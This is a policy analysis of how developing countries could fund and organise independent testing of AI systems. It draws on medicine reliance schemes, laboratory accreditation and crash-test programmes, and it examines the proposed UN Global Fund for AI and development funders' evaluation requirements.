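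It can be so small because it accepts only medicines that a trusted authority has already approved. These authorities include the WHO's prequalification programme and the regulators of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil and Cuba. The applicant sends documents, and the reviewers check that the formula, packaging, approved uses and factory match the original approval. They do not repeat the clinical trials, but they do look for evidence that the medicine remains stable in the hot, humid local conditions.

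If the result is favourable, the system issues a certificate recommending the medicine. Each government is then supposed to accept or reject it within 60 days. Neither the manufacturer nor the government has to take part. Liberti and colleagues had no data on how many countries acted on the recommendations. They cite a regional survey in which only 55 percent of countries in the non-Latin Caribbean had a law requiring medicines to be registered before sale. In a country with no such law, a company can sell a medicine without the certificate.

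The Caribbean system was much quicker to build than the African agency. Health ministers agreed to it in 2014, the Caribbean Public Health Agency added it as a new unit in 2016, and it was assessing products in 2017. It didn't need its own treaty, building or legal department. Three or four countries that wanted to test AI could similarly add a unit to an existing regional health agency or university.

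A small staff has risks, however. The median time from application to recommendation rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018. The only full-time officer left in December 2017, and the next one did not start until March. The vacancy does not explain the whole delay, because the system also began receiving products that took more work to verify. Each median also covers only ten or eleven products. Liberti and colleagues call the system effective and efficient, but one of them worked there, and they measured how quickly it processed applications rather than whether patients got better medicines.

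By June 2025 it had recommended 353 products and shared 742 safety reports with its members, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). The reports cover problems that appear after a product goes on sale, such as side effects and counterfeit medicines. An AI centre would need a similar reporting system so that a hospital in one country could warn other countries when an update made a chatbot worse.

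The system was free for applicants until November 2019, according to Stabroek News' *Caribbean Public Health Agency sets fee for medicines recommendation* (2019). Manufacturers now pay $300 per application and local importers pay $150, and both pay again when a recommendation expires. The system has recommended about 42 products a year. Even if it received twice that many applications, all at the higher price, it would earn only about $25,000 a year, excluding renewal fees. In 2023 the system still depended on the Gates Foundation and the Pan American Health Organization, according to DIA Global Forum's *Special Section*. Fees this low would cover even less of the cost of testing an AI system, since grading the chatbot in the earlier example would cost €24,000.

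Reliance also did not get the Caribbean reviewers the confidential product information they wanted, because the large foreign regulators did not share it. Liberti and colleagues explain that big agencies have heavy workloads and little to gain from confidentiality agreements with very small ones. A small AI centre should expect similar treatment from the institutes that test frontier models, and might have to settle for short summaries of their results.

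### Accreditation in southern Africa

A country needs to know that a laboratory abroad is competent before relying on its test results. The Southern African Development Community Accreditation Service (SADCAS), based in Gaborone, Botswana, checks this for countries in the region that have no accreditation body of their own. Its members share one pool of managers and trained assessors, and each has a local contact point for laboratories.

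Suppose a food laboratory in Malawi wants to prove it can measure a poisonous mould in maize. It applies to SADCAS for accreditation in that test under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors read its procedures, check the staff's training and the calibration of the equipment, and watch someone carry out the test. The laboratory must also show that its method works, state how uncertain its results are, and protect its staff from pressure to change them.

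The laboratory would normally measure samples that other laboratories have also measured, to see whether the results agree. It must correct any faults the assessors find. People who did not carry out the assessment then decide whether to accredit the laboratory. The accreditor returns for regular checks and can withdraw its approval. SADCAS never decides whether a particular bag of maize is safe, and accreditation for one test does not cover the laboratory's other work.

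An AI laboratory could apply for equally narrow accreditation, such as for finding serious errors in Swahili farm advice. It would have to show that its graders reliably notice a wrong pesticide dose. An accreditor could check this by sending the same 300 answers to laboratories in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam and comparing their grades. A laboratory should not get accreditation for automated grading if its automated grader disagrees with people as often as the automated graders did in the government institutes' agent test.

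Mutual recognition lets an accredited result count abroad. Accreditation bodies examine one another, and those that pass join an arrangement created by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, under which they treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Germany can therefore accept a maize test from an accredited laboratory in Malawi without paying for another. The German authorities can still demand their own test if German law requires one, because the arrangement binds accreditation bodies and not governments.

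SADCAS registered as a non-profit company in 2005 and took about ten years to get this international recognition for testing laboratories. South Africa's accreditation body helped it in the early years, while Norway and governments in the region helped fund it. It charges laboratories for applications, assessments and continued accreditation, and has aimed to replace public funding with these fees.

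Laboratories pay for accreditation because their customers or regulators want accredited results, and an exporter may lose a sale without them. Few AI evaluators have customers who want this. Dias reports, from an interview, that the companies in developing countries that pay for AI assurance mainly have international clients and do so because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. A southern African accreditor might get no applications for even an excellent AI laboratory scheme unless governments in the region started asking for accredited tests.

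Introducing accreditation too early could also do damage. Dias warns that very demanding professional standards could drive local evaluators out of business, because they often have unconventional careers and struggle to get internationally recognised qualifications. Large foreign firms, which know less about the local languages and institutions, would then do most of the testing. A centre could first publish its methods and compare results with other laboratories, then apply for accreditation once it had enough work to justify the expense.

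### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Many AI companies will show buyers a different kind of certificate, for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. To meet the standard, an organisation must have an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess risks and effects on the public, monitor its systems, and correct problems. A certifier checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them.

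To get certified, the company that sells the Tigrinya translation tool might show that it has a procedure for assessing risks to patients, that a manager signed the assessment, and that it records complaints. It would not have to show that the translations are right. A certificate can also cover a company with many other products, so a buyer should check whether the certificate includes the relevant one.

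An accreditation body can in turn check the certifier against another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management. This check makes it more likely that the certifier did its job properly, but that job doesn't include testing the translations. A hospital would need a separate test report, preferably from a laboratory accredited for that kind of test.

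The management standard is still useful, because a company that records complaints and controls changes to its software is more likely to notice a bad update than one that does neither. Dias suggests that countries that struggle to test AI systems could treat good organisational practice as a minimum safeguard. This is reasonable for a simple office tool, but for a tool that advises on doses it would be a poor substitute for grading a few hundred of the tool's answers, which would cost a ministry a few thousand euros.

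Even management certification may not be feasible yet, because certifiers in many developing countries lack the staff and money to add AI to their work. One of Dias's interviewees said that the people involved do not yet fully understand ISO/IEC 42001. Public budgets are also small. Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the British AI institute in 2025.

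### Car safety without legal power

Latin NCAP, the car safety programme for Latin America and the Caribbean, can test a car without the manufacturer's permission by buying one from an ordinary dealer. It usually chooses the version with the least safety equipment. It then crashes the car under controlled conditions, measures the forces on dummies, and publishes a rating of up to five stars. Manufacturers can also sponsor tests. Since the programme began in 2010, its supporters have included charities, motoring organisations and the Inter-American Development Bank.

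A car safety rating programme can't ban a car or order a recall. Its influence comes from buyers, journalists and governments who read the ratings, and from manufacturers who want to avoid bad publicity. Relying on publicity makes it easier to start than a regulator, but a company willing to put up with bad publicity can keep selling the car.

The best-known example is the Nissan Tsuru, an old design that sold well in Mexico because it was cheap. Latin NCAP gave it zero stars in 2013. In 2016 Latin NCAP and two other safety organisations crashed a Tsuru, Nissan's cheapest saloon in Mexico, head-on into a Versa, its cheapest in the United States. The Tsuru had no airbags, and its driver would probably have died, while the Versa's driver would probably have had only minor injuries.

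Around the time of the crash test, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru in May 2017. It is hard to tell how much the ratings influenced this decision, because Mexico had also adopted stricter safety rules that would soon have applied to the car. Publicity probably helped, but slowly, since people could still buy a new Tsuru for more than three years after it got no stars.

Star ratings for the same model can differ between regions too. The Renault Duster got no stars from Latin NCAP in 2021, while the European version, sold as a Dacia, got three from Euro NCAP in 2017. The two programmes used different tests and scoring rules, so the gap does not measure exactly how much safer the European car was. The Tsuru crash was more convincing because both cars went through the same collision. An AI centre could do the equivalent by asking a chatbot the same medical questions in English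 and Tigrinya and having doctors grade both sets of answers by the same rules.

Latin NCAP's practice of buying its test cars from dealers is also worth copying, because it prevents manufacturers from preparing a special car for the test. For a public chatbot, a centre could similarly open ordinary accounts, use the free version on a cheap phone, and publish the results without asking the supplier. But it could not get access to a ministry's fraud detection system or a bank's credit scoring system this way, because they are not available to the public.

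### How far the comparison holds

A medicine stays the same long enough for a slow review to be useful. Its manufacturer has to tell regulators about important changes to the ingredients or the factory, and may need approval for them. By contrast, an AI supplier can change a model remotely overnight. If a chatbot got a major update every three months, it would be about five versions ahead by the end of an assessment that took as long as an East African joint review plus national registration.

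A deadline for members' decisions, like the one in the Caribbean system, would shorten the process. A hospital's contract could also require the supplier to keep the old version running after an update until the centre had repeated its main tests. That would not work for a free public chatbot, because its supplier has no such contract.

Medicines and cars also have widely accepted tests. A generic medicine must reach the bloodstream in about the same amount and at the same speed as the original. Crash laboratories use standard barriers, speeds and dummies. There is no comparable agreement on how to test a farm chatbot, and the right pass mark for an AI tool depends on what it is used for. In Singapore's assurance pilot, which paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing specialists, acceptable error rates for clinical tools differed sharply from those for customer service chatbots.

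Some of the practitioners Dias interviewed therefore thought that international standards should deal mainly with testers' expertise and openness, and leave out specific methods and pass marks. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly lets a laboratory choose its method if it can show that the method works. This approach is sensible for accreditation, but a health ministry would still have to decide how many dangerous answers it will tolerate.

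Users also affect how well medicines and car safety features work, since patients forget to take tablets and drivers don't wear seat belts. But a chatbot's answer also depends on how the user words the question, and the officers in the Nairobi trial often did not follow good advice. Nothing can stand in for a busy clinical officer in a test the way a crash dummy stands in for a driver.

Patient records are also harder to send to a laboratory abroad than a box of tablets, because a hospital may not be allowed to send them. According to Dias, AICE Africa, the technical partner in the Eswatini centre, has had to assess AI safety using federated learning, in which the data stays where it is and software works on each set of records separately. AICE Africa combined this with blockchain cryptography, which made the work difficult and expensive. Dias argues that anonymising the records could have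 protected privacy just as well at a fraction of the cost, but the law did not allow it.

The largest difference is probably legal. The Caribbean system can manage with two pharmacists because strong regulators elsewhere have already made companies prove that their medicines work. No authority has done the same for most AI systems, so a regional centre would have to do and pay for more of the testing itself.

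A group of countries could create its own legal requirement, but this may be harder for AI than for medicines. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act led to threats of tariffs and other trade measures, and that most developing countries would find such pressure harder to resist, especially those that depend on foreign aid. A rule that covers only government purchases might provoke less opposition than a general ban on untested systems. Hospitals already ask for proof that a medicine is registered before they buy it, and they could likewise ask for a test report before buying a chatbot.

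## The proposed Global Fund for AI

Several of the regional medicines bodies started with donor money and still depend on it, and a regional AI centre would probably start the same way. One large possible source is the Global Fund for AI, a voluntary fund that would help developing countries build basic AI capacity. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), wants it to raise $3 billion. In early December 2026 it was still a proposal, and the detailed plan he published does not provide for testing AI systems.

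### From an advisory report to a $3 billion target

The idea comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres had convened. The advisory body recommended a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country enough capacity to understand what AI could do for it, adapt models to local needs and join international work on AI. It said no existing global fund had the scale and mandate to do this.

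Governments were more cautious in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted the same month. They asked Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options". These had to take the advisory body's recommendations into account and complement existing UN funds, according to the text quoted in *Objective 5.9*, a page of the UN's progress tracker for the Compact.

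Guterres answered in July 2025 with a report to the General Assembly, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund. The following month the Assembly created two other AI bodies, the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

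In February 2026, Guterres publicly appealed for the money at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). UN India quotes him as saying that $3 billion is "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", which is true only of a company with annual revenue above $300 billion. The comparison shows that the industry could afford the sum, but not that anyone will contribute it.

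### Where the proposal stands

Guterres was still proposing the Fund on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The summit ended with an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI. These proposals and the appeal are not funding pledges.

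There is no public sign that the General Assembly has decided to create the Fund, that any organisation has agreed to host it, or that any donor has promised or paid money. The UN's tracker lists only one milestone for the Compact's request, the delivery of Guterres's report, and marks it as completed.

The Fund will lose its most prominent advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. A new Secretary-General could take up the proposal or drop it, since the Compact asked only for the report.

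Governments are also divided over what the UN should do about AI. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union objected. The vote is a poor measure of support for the Fund because the draft was about the UN's role in AI discussions, Russia introduced it, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural.

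Zambia abstained for a more relevant reason: nobody, it complained, had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue. If the UN has trouble paying for delegates to attend a meeting, raising billions for computers and training will be much harder.

American opposition goes further. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue on AI drift towards global governance, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. A voluntary grant-making fund does not govern anyone and could start without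 American money. But many of the large technology companies Guterres hopes will contribute are American and may not want to annoy their government.

### Five tiers and a minimum capacity

Guterres's plan sorts countries into five tiers according to how far they have got with AI.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No working AI strategy, few experts, unreliable power and internet | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own revenue |
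| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, first pilots in health, education or farming | Mostly the same |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized data centres, better university courses, some start-ups | Development banks and philanthropy, with some private investment |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in public services and business, stable power | Development banks and a growing share of private investment |
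| 4, "AI developers" | Companies that train large models of their own | Private investors and lenders |

He does not assign countries to tiers, but expects the lowest two to consist mostly of the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 percent of all UN members.

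The Fund would give priority to tier 0, and to tier 1 where appropriate, because private investors see little chance of a return there. Over two to four years, it would try to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some others towards tier 2. It would pay for what Guterres calls a minimum irreducible capacity, made up of skills, computing, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. A country might get a small computing cluster with access to cloud services, a national AI centre to manage it, training for officials and engineers, and datasets in its own languages. The country would adapt existing models instead of building new ones.

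Guterres expects this minimum to be similar in size in every country at first. He does not say how many countries the first group would include. As a rough guide, 92 UN members belong to at least one of the three vulnerable categories. Dividing $1 billion to $3 billion equally among them would give each about $11 million to $33 million, or $2.7 million to $8.2 million a year over four years.

Equal amounts make some sense for a first computing cluster but less for language work, since a country with forty languages needs many more translators and native-speaking graders than a country with two.

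### Who would decide

A country would apply with a proposal that set out its goals, activities and budget. Independent technical panels would assess the proposal, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide the Fund's decisions. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. An administrative agent, not yet chosen, would run the Fund day to day.

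Some grants would be performance-based, so the Fund would release money as a country reached agreed targets. A ministry might receive the first payment for a plan, the second when its computers were running, and the third when it had trained fifty engineers.

The proposed fund is modelled on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and worked in over 100 countries. Committees in each country design the programmes, outside experts review the proposals, later payments depend on results, and an inspector general can investigate how recipients spend the money.

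AI capacity is harder to measure than health care. A malaria programme can count the people it has treated with a drug that trials have shown to work. An AI programme can count trained engineers and installed processors, but these could sit idle or run a harmful system. Guterres partly addresses this by asking for an annual public report on how changes in AI use affect development and for independent evaluations of the projects.

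### Small shares of large sums

Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. Because many of them are short of money, Guterres also looks for new sources, starting with the technology industry. A group of large platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase.

Every $1 trillion of transactions would bring in $100 million to $500 million. Raising $3 billion in one year would require $6 trillion of transactions on the platforms at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one. Guterres does not say which transactions would count or name a company willing to join. He suggests that cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations.

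His precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, an international health organisation. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, but that is only roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the Fund would need seven to eight years to raise $1 billion and about 23 years to raise $3 billion. Governments that adopted the airline charge also made it compulsory, whereas a platform could leave the technology scheme whenever its profits fell or a competitor refused to join.

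### Bonds, debt relief and loans

Another option is to borrow against future aid, as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, does through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. Donor countries sign legally binding pledges that run for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the facility's finances, sells investors bonds backed by the pledges. Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

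If donors pledged $100 million a year to the AI fund for ten years and investors wanted 4 percent interest, bonds backed by those pledges would sell for about $811 million today. The other $189 million of the donors' $1 billion would go on interest. Paying that interest may be worthwhile for vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year is protected for years and may not infect others, but computers bought early also go out of date early.

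Guterres thinks bonds would suit large projects such as data centres. They would suit a testing centre less well, since its main expenses would be staff and graders, which recur every year. The binding pledges would help the centre more, because it could plan around a known income.

Under debt relief, a creditor might cancel $20 million that a country owes, on condition that its government spends the same amount on AI. Milestones could include installing a minimum amount of computing capacity or training a set number of professionals. This helps if the government would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it was never going to repay, the deal requires new spending without freeing any money to cover it.

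Development banks could also lend alongside the Fund's grants. They know how to finance infrastructure and already work with the governments concerned. But a loan is easier to justify for a data centre that can sell computing time than for a testing team whose main benefit might be preventing a ministry from buying a bad system. Guterres advises tier 0 countries to begin with their own revenue, philanthropy or aid.

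### Would it pay for testing?

The United Nations report does not provide for testing AI systems. The "independent evaluations" it calls for would check whether the money for the Fund's projects was well spent. The national AI centres would manage shared resources, assess the needs of different sectors, lead training and help the country take part in discussions of standards, but their listed tasks do not include testing.

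A few passages come close to discussing testing. The minimum capacity is supposed to support "safe experimentation" and help regulators write rules based on risk. Guterres also praises a German training programme in which officials develop guidelines for buying AI, tools for assessing the impact of algorithms, and plans for regulatory sandboxes. A ministry official with that training would be better able to ask for a test, but the ministry would still need somebody to carry it out.

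An applicant could reasonably argue that a testing centre fits under the existing headings. Native speakers who write and grade questions are a form of skill, a set of Tigrinya medical questions is data, and running a model on them takes computing. But data meant for developers cannot also serve as secret test questions, so the centre would need separate money for those.

The omission matters because the Fund would help governments try out AI in public services. If it succeeded, hospitals and ministries in the poorest countries would have more AI systems, but not necessarily anyone to check them.

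*Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from Oxford, similarly builds its framework for AI finance on data, algorithms and computing. Testing would need all three, so it could easily become nobody's responsibility.

UN thinking has changed since July 2025, though. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel published a brief on AI capacity, which lists the ability to evaluate AI systems as one of the factors that determine whether countries benefit from them. The brief also notes that test sets developed with native speakers let a country see how a system performs in its own languages (UNIN, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). In Bridgetown, Guterres said the summit could help every country test whether AI works safely in local conditions.

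President Macron of France told the General Assembly that every region should be able to scrutinise the AI systems it uses. Governments that agree could ask to add evaluation as a seventh part of the Fund's minimum capacity. The Assembly has not yet approved a design for the Fund, so no approved text would have to change.

### Whether a regional body could apply

The plan does not specify who could apply. Most of it treats the recipient as a country, with a national strategy, national ownership of the work and a committee that coordinates applications. It refers most clearly to regional work when discussing bonds, which could pay for "national or regional AI capacity-building programmes" that need a lot of money early on. Guterres also invites countries to set up centres for exchange and cooperation within a UN-supported network. The centres would coordinate help and gather donated services,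 but the plan does not list evaluation among their tasks.

A strict rule favouring the lowest tiers could also exclude a regional testing centre. The country best able to host one would probably have good universities and reliable power, which might put it in tier 2, while the neighbours that most needed the tests could be in tier 0. The Fund might then pay for computers in each of the poorer countries but reject the laboratory they would share. It could avoid this by considering which countries a centre serves rather than where it is located.

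If the Fund accepted only national applications, neighbouring governments could still include the same centre in each of their plans. Five countries, for example, might each ask for a fifth of the centre's budget. But one rejected application or missed target would leave the centre short of money, so the governments would need to agree beforehand who would make up the difference.

Performance-based grants would need careful targets too. Paying a centre for each completed test would give it a reason to choose easy systems and test them quickly, while paying for each approved system would give it a reason to be lenient. A safer target would be the number of tests completed using an agreed method, with results published whatever the verdict. An outside laboratory could regrade a sample of the answers.

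Even if the application succeeded, the support would be temporary. Guterres suggests that the Fund could be time-limited and close once it had reached its goals. A time limit is sensible for an effort to get countries started, and it discourages a permanent bureaucracy, but the centre would have to retest systems long after the Fund had closed.

### How much voluntary money the UN can raise

The UN already has a voluntary fund for digital work, but it has raised little money. The Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, had commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to its publication *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The fund's donors are nine governments, including Germany, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and three philanthropic organisations, including the Gates Foundation. The Global Fund for AI would need more than a hundred times those commitments to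 reach even $1 billion.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the smaller fund mostly pays for coordination, meetings and guidance. It helped sustain the work that led to the scientific panel and the global dialogue. It also supports safeguards for digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, which nine countries are implementing and 16 more have asked for help with. Donors might give more to a fund that put computers and trained staff in particular countries.

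The fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria is better evidence that voluntary contributions can raise enough money. Its $65 billion comes to almost $3 billion a year, about as much as Guterres wants for AI in total. But its donors were responding to epidemics that killed millions a year, and they could see the drugs' effects. Few governments will feel the same urgency about a lack of computing power.

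Several large donors have cut their aid budgets. The UN itself has also been short of cash because members pay their dues late or not in full. Contributions to a pooled fund are separate from those dues, so the shortage would not directly reduce the fund's grants, but it could leave the UN with too few staff to set the fund up.

Guterres acknowledges "growing fiscal pressures" but calls it short-sighted to cut AI investment now. He argues that the money would be an investment rather than charity, because countries with working AI infrastructure become new markets. That may persuade technology companies and some finance ministries, but it is a weaker argument for a donor choosing between AI and vaccines, who would also have to believe that AI will do as much good as the spending it replaces. Contributions from platforms would avoid that choice if they were new money, which is probably why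 Guterres gives them so much attention.

A regional centre would gain little from a larger Digital Cooperation Fund under its present rules. Organisations outside the UN can join its projects, but they must bring their own resources, and they receive no money and take no part in decisions. The advisory body noticed a similar problem with other UN funds, which do not always pay governments or outside organisations directly. The Global Fund for AI would need different rules to support an independent laboratory.

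### What donors might want in return

A pooled fund gives each donor less control than a direct grant does. If a technology company's contribution is mixed with money from twenty governments, the company cannot easily threaten to withdraw it from a centre whose evaluation its chatbot has failed. The technical panels would add some protection, and Guterres says the advisory group should work "without undue preponderance of commercial interests".

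The protection is incomplete because donors would also sit on the steering committee. Guterres wants contributions and decisions to be public, but says financial reports would show the Fund's spending only in total. Outsiders would need the details of each grant to see, for example, whether money for testing stopped after a bad result. Companies should have no vote on evaluation grants to a centre that might test their products.

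Donated services could be a bigger problem than donated money. Under the plan, companies could provide cheap computing credits or training in return for new customers and a chance to recruit local talent. A ministry that learns AI on one company's free cloud service may well buy that company's products later. A testing centre that ran on the same credits would depend on a supplier it was supposed to judge. It could instead accept credits from several competing companies, or ask the Fund for cash and buy its own computing.

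### Overlap with other funds

In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, much larger than the proposed Global Fund for AI. According to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*, the technology company Qhala, Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre facilitated the agreement, with support from the Gates Foundation. Guterres warned a few months later that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. There is still no public sign that the African fund is operating.

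The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are further along with a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they were beginning work in five countries in October 2026. A donor interested in African AI might reasonably prefer this initiative because it has already started, while the proposed Global Fund has no host.

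Guterres recognises that a larger number of funds could duplicate administration, compete for the same donors, and support projects that do not match what countries need. His main reply is that existing announcements leave gaps. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing. These gaps are a good reason for a global fund to concentrate on the Caribbean, the Pacific and the poorer parts of Asia, but a weaker reason to build a second set of programmes in Africa.

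He also proposes a coordination platform that would not depend on the Fund. Donors would meet every quarter to compare their plans, agree on shared goals and look for projects to finance together, while keeping control of their own money. This might help avoid a problem seen in climate finance, where the many separate funds have been hard to coordinate.

The platform may be the most realistic part of the plan, because it would need only a small staff, not billions in funding. It could also do more for a regional testing centre than the Fund as now designed. One of its jobs would be to find joint projects for countries with similar problems, and a shared set of medical AI tests in Swahili or Portuguese could be one. Existing donors could then pay for the tests without waiting for the General Assembly to act.

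## Fees, public budgets and evaluation as a condition of funding

The Global Fund for AI may never open, but development banks, aid agencies and foundations already pay for AI in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want these funders to pay for testing too. Anyone who finances an AI system would require an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. This condition could be written into grants, development loans, purchasing contracts or national budgets.

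### What the condition would involve

Suppose a development bank lends a health ministry $5 million for a chatbot that advises nurses. Under the proposal, part of the loan would pay for evaluation, so the ministry would not have to find extra money for it. Testing would begin at the design stage and continue after launch, and would be more thorough for systems with more power over people. The evaluators would look mainly at what happens to patients, with help from local experts and communities. The bank would also cover AI in the checks it already makes on borrowers and in its usual evaluations of whether projects work.

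The ministry would also agree, before the results were known, to publish the findings. Eticas has good reason to insist on this, since the institutions that commissioned its child-welfare audit never released it. The last request is that funders pay for test materials that work with any supplier's model, so that each evaluation makes later ones cheaper.

Funders could do all this without new legislation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is between $350 million and $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. Governments may not need new laws either. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that laws on procurement and on measuring the performance of public programmes already give authorities a mandate to evaluate AI rigorously.

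### Whether testers appear when somebody pays

The proposal assumes that firms and universities will train testers once ministries need an evaluation to get a loan. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that American securities law created the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s. They also cite the Equator Principles, under which banks have since 2003 required borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. The principles helped create a profession of assessors in developing countries.

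That is good evidence that a requirement creates jobs, but weaker evidence that it produces good assessments. More than 100 private banks follow the Equator Principles, which rely on standards from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. *A Stronger Sustainability Framework at the International Finance Corporation*, by the campaign group Inclusive Development International, argues that flaws in those standards contribute to widespread human rights abuses and environmental damage. IFC is now revising the standards and plans two rounds of public consultation on the drafts, which would be an obvious opportunity to add AI.

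Their other main precedent is the registration of clinical trials. In 2005, medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and the number of trials on the main American register tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57 percent before mandatory registration to 8 percent after it. The journals' rule can't explain that fall, because the figures come from a study by Kaplan and Irvin that divided the trials at the year 2000, five years before the rule. The study also covered only 55 trials, and ordinary heart treatment had improved in the meantime, which makes it harder for a new treatment to do better.

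Registration is a better precedent for requiring publication than for building testing capacity, because it costs very little and needs no new profession. Funders could copy it immediately by requiring every AI project team to state publicly, before starting work, what it will measure.

A 2024 government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, although no general law there requires AI audits, so customers can evidently create a market without being forced to. But demand doesn't guarantee experienced auditors. In a survey of self-described algorithmic auditors, only 37 percent had ever taken part in an audit. If a dozen funders made evaluation a condition of funding at the same time, established foreign firms would probably win most of the early contracts, because it takes years to train local staff such as Tigrinya-speaking test engineers. Funders could give local teams time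 to grow by starting with their riskiest projects and requiring a local partner.

### What funders require now

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that, to their knowledge, none of the main funders makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Current rules mostly support this claim.

The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Framework Resources* lists optional guidance for borrowers on subjects from dam safety to animal health, but nothing on AI or digital risk. Borrowers still have to assess a project's social risks in general, and a cautious official could ask them to include AI.

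The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) goes further by requiring its clients to identify and manage digital risks, including those of AI that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk (*Digital risks*, 2026). A client that uses high-risk AI should have a management system in line with ISO/IEC 42001, with human oversight and monitoring after launch. But EBRD does not necessarily expect a third party to certify that system, and a certificate would not show that the AI works.

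The Asian Development Bank wants software that would turn its eight principles for responsible AI into automated checks. Its *Extensible Responsible AI Technical Controls Evaluator (XRAE)* describes this as a way to rely less on specialists' manual reviews. The checks would cover AI that developers build or buy, and the paper does not mention independent evaluation of borrowers' projects. The checks could cheaply catch a missing document or an abusive answer, but the government institutes' joint tests suggest they would be less reliable in languages such as Telugu and Swahili.

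The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) paid for the Laura audit, and its *Regional Dialogue on AI Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* presents a framework with guidelines for using AI responsibly. One IDB project also finances certifications and measurement tools. None of these makes evaluation a general condition of funding. Germany supports a questionnaire for development financiers, BMZ Digital.Global's *Digital Rights Check for Development Finance*, but the financiers' own staff or clients fill it in.

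A development bank can't require a test if it doesn't know that a project contains AI. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, examined 3,450 projects at nine development banks in 2023 and 2024. It concluded in *Development Finance Institutions and Digital Risks* that the banks had significant and growing digital risks that they were not systematically identifying. Its main recommendation was that they adopt enforceable standards.

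Foundations' rules vary from one call for proposals to the next. For grants of up to $150,000 for AI that encourages charitable giving, the Gates Foundation asked applicants to show "thoughtful awareness" of ethical issues but did not require a separate answer about them, according to Research Connect's *Gates Foundation Grand Challenges*. It was stricter about AI that advises people on contraception, for which Grand Challenges' *AI consumer engagement for family planning rules and guidelines* lists safety and confidentiality among the selection criteria. The budget for those projects is for deploying and evaluating tools rather than building them. EVAH, which the foundation helps to fund, pays for evaluation and little else. But a foundation that pays for evaluation in some programmes can still fund untested systems in others.

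The clearest exception is in tuberculosis screening. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria publishes a *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025), which grant recipients can use to decide what to buy. It includes AI software that checks chest X-rays for signs of the disease and meets the fund's quality rules. The World Health Organization approved six such products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The Stop TB Partnership's purchasing service is also preselecting suppliers, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026).

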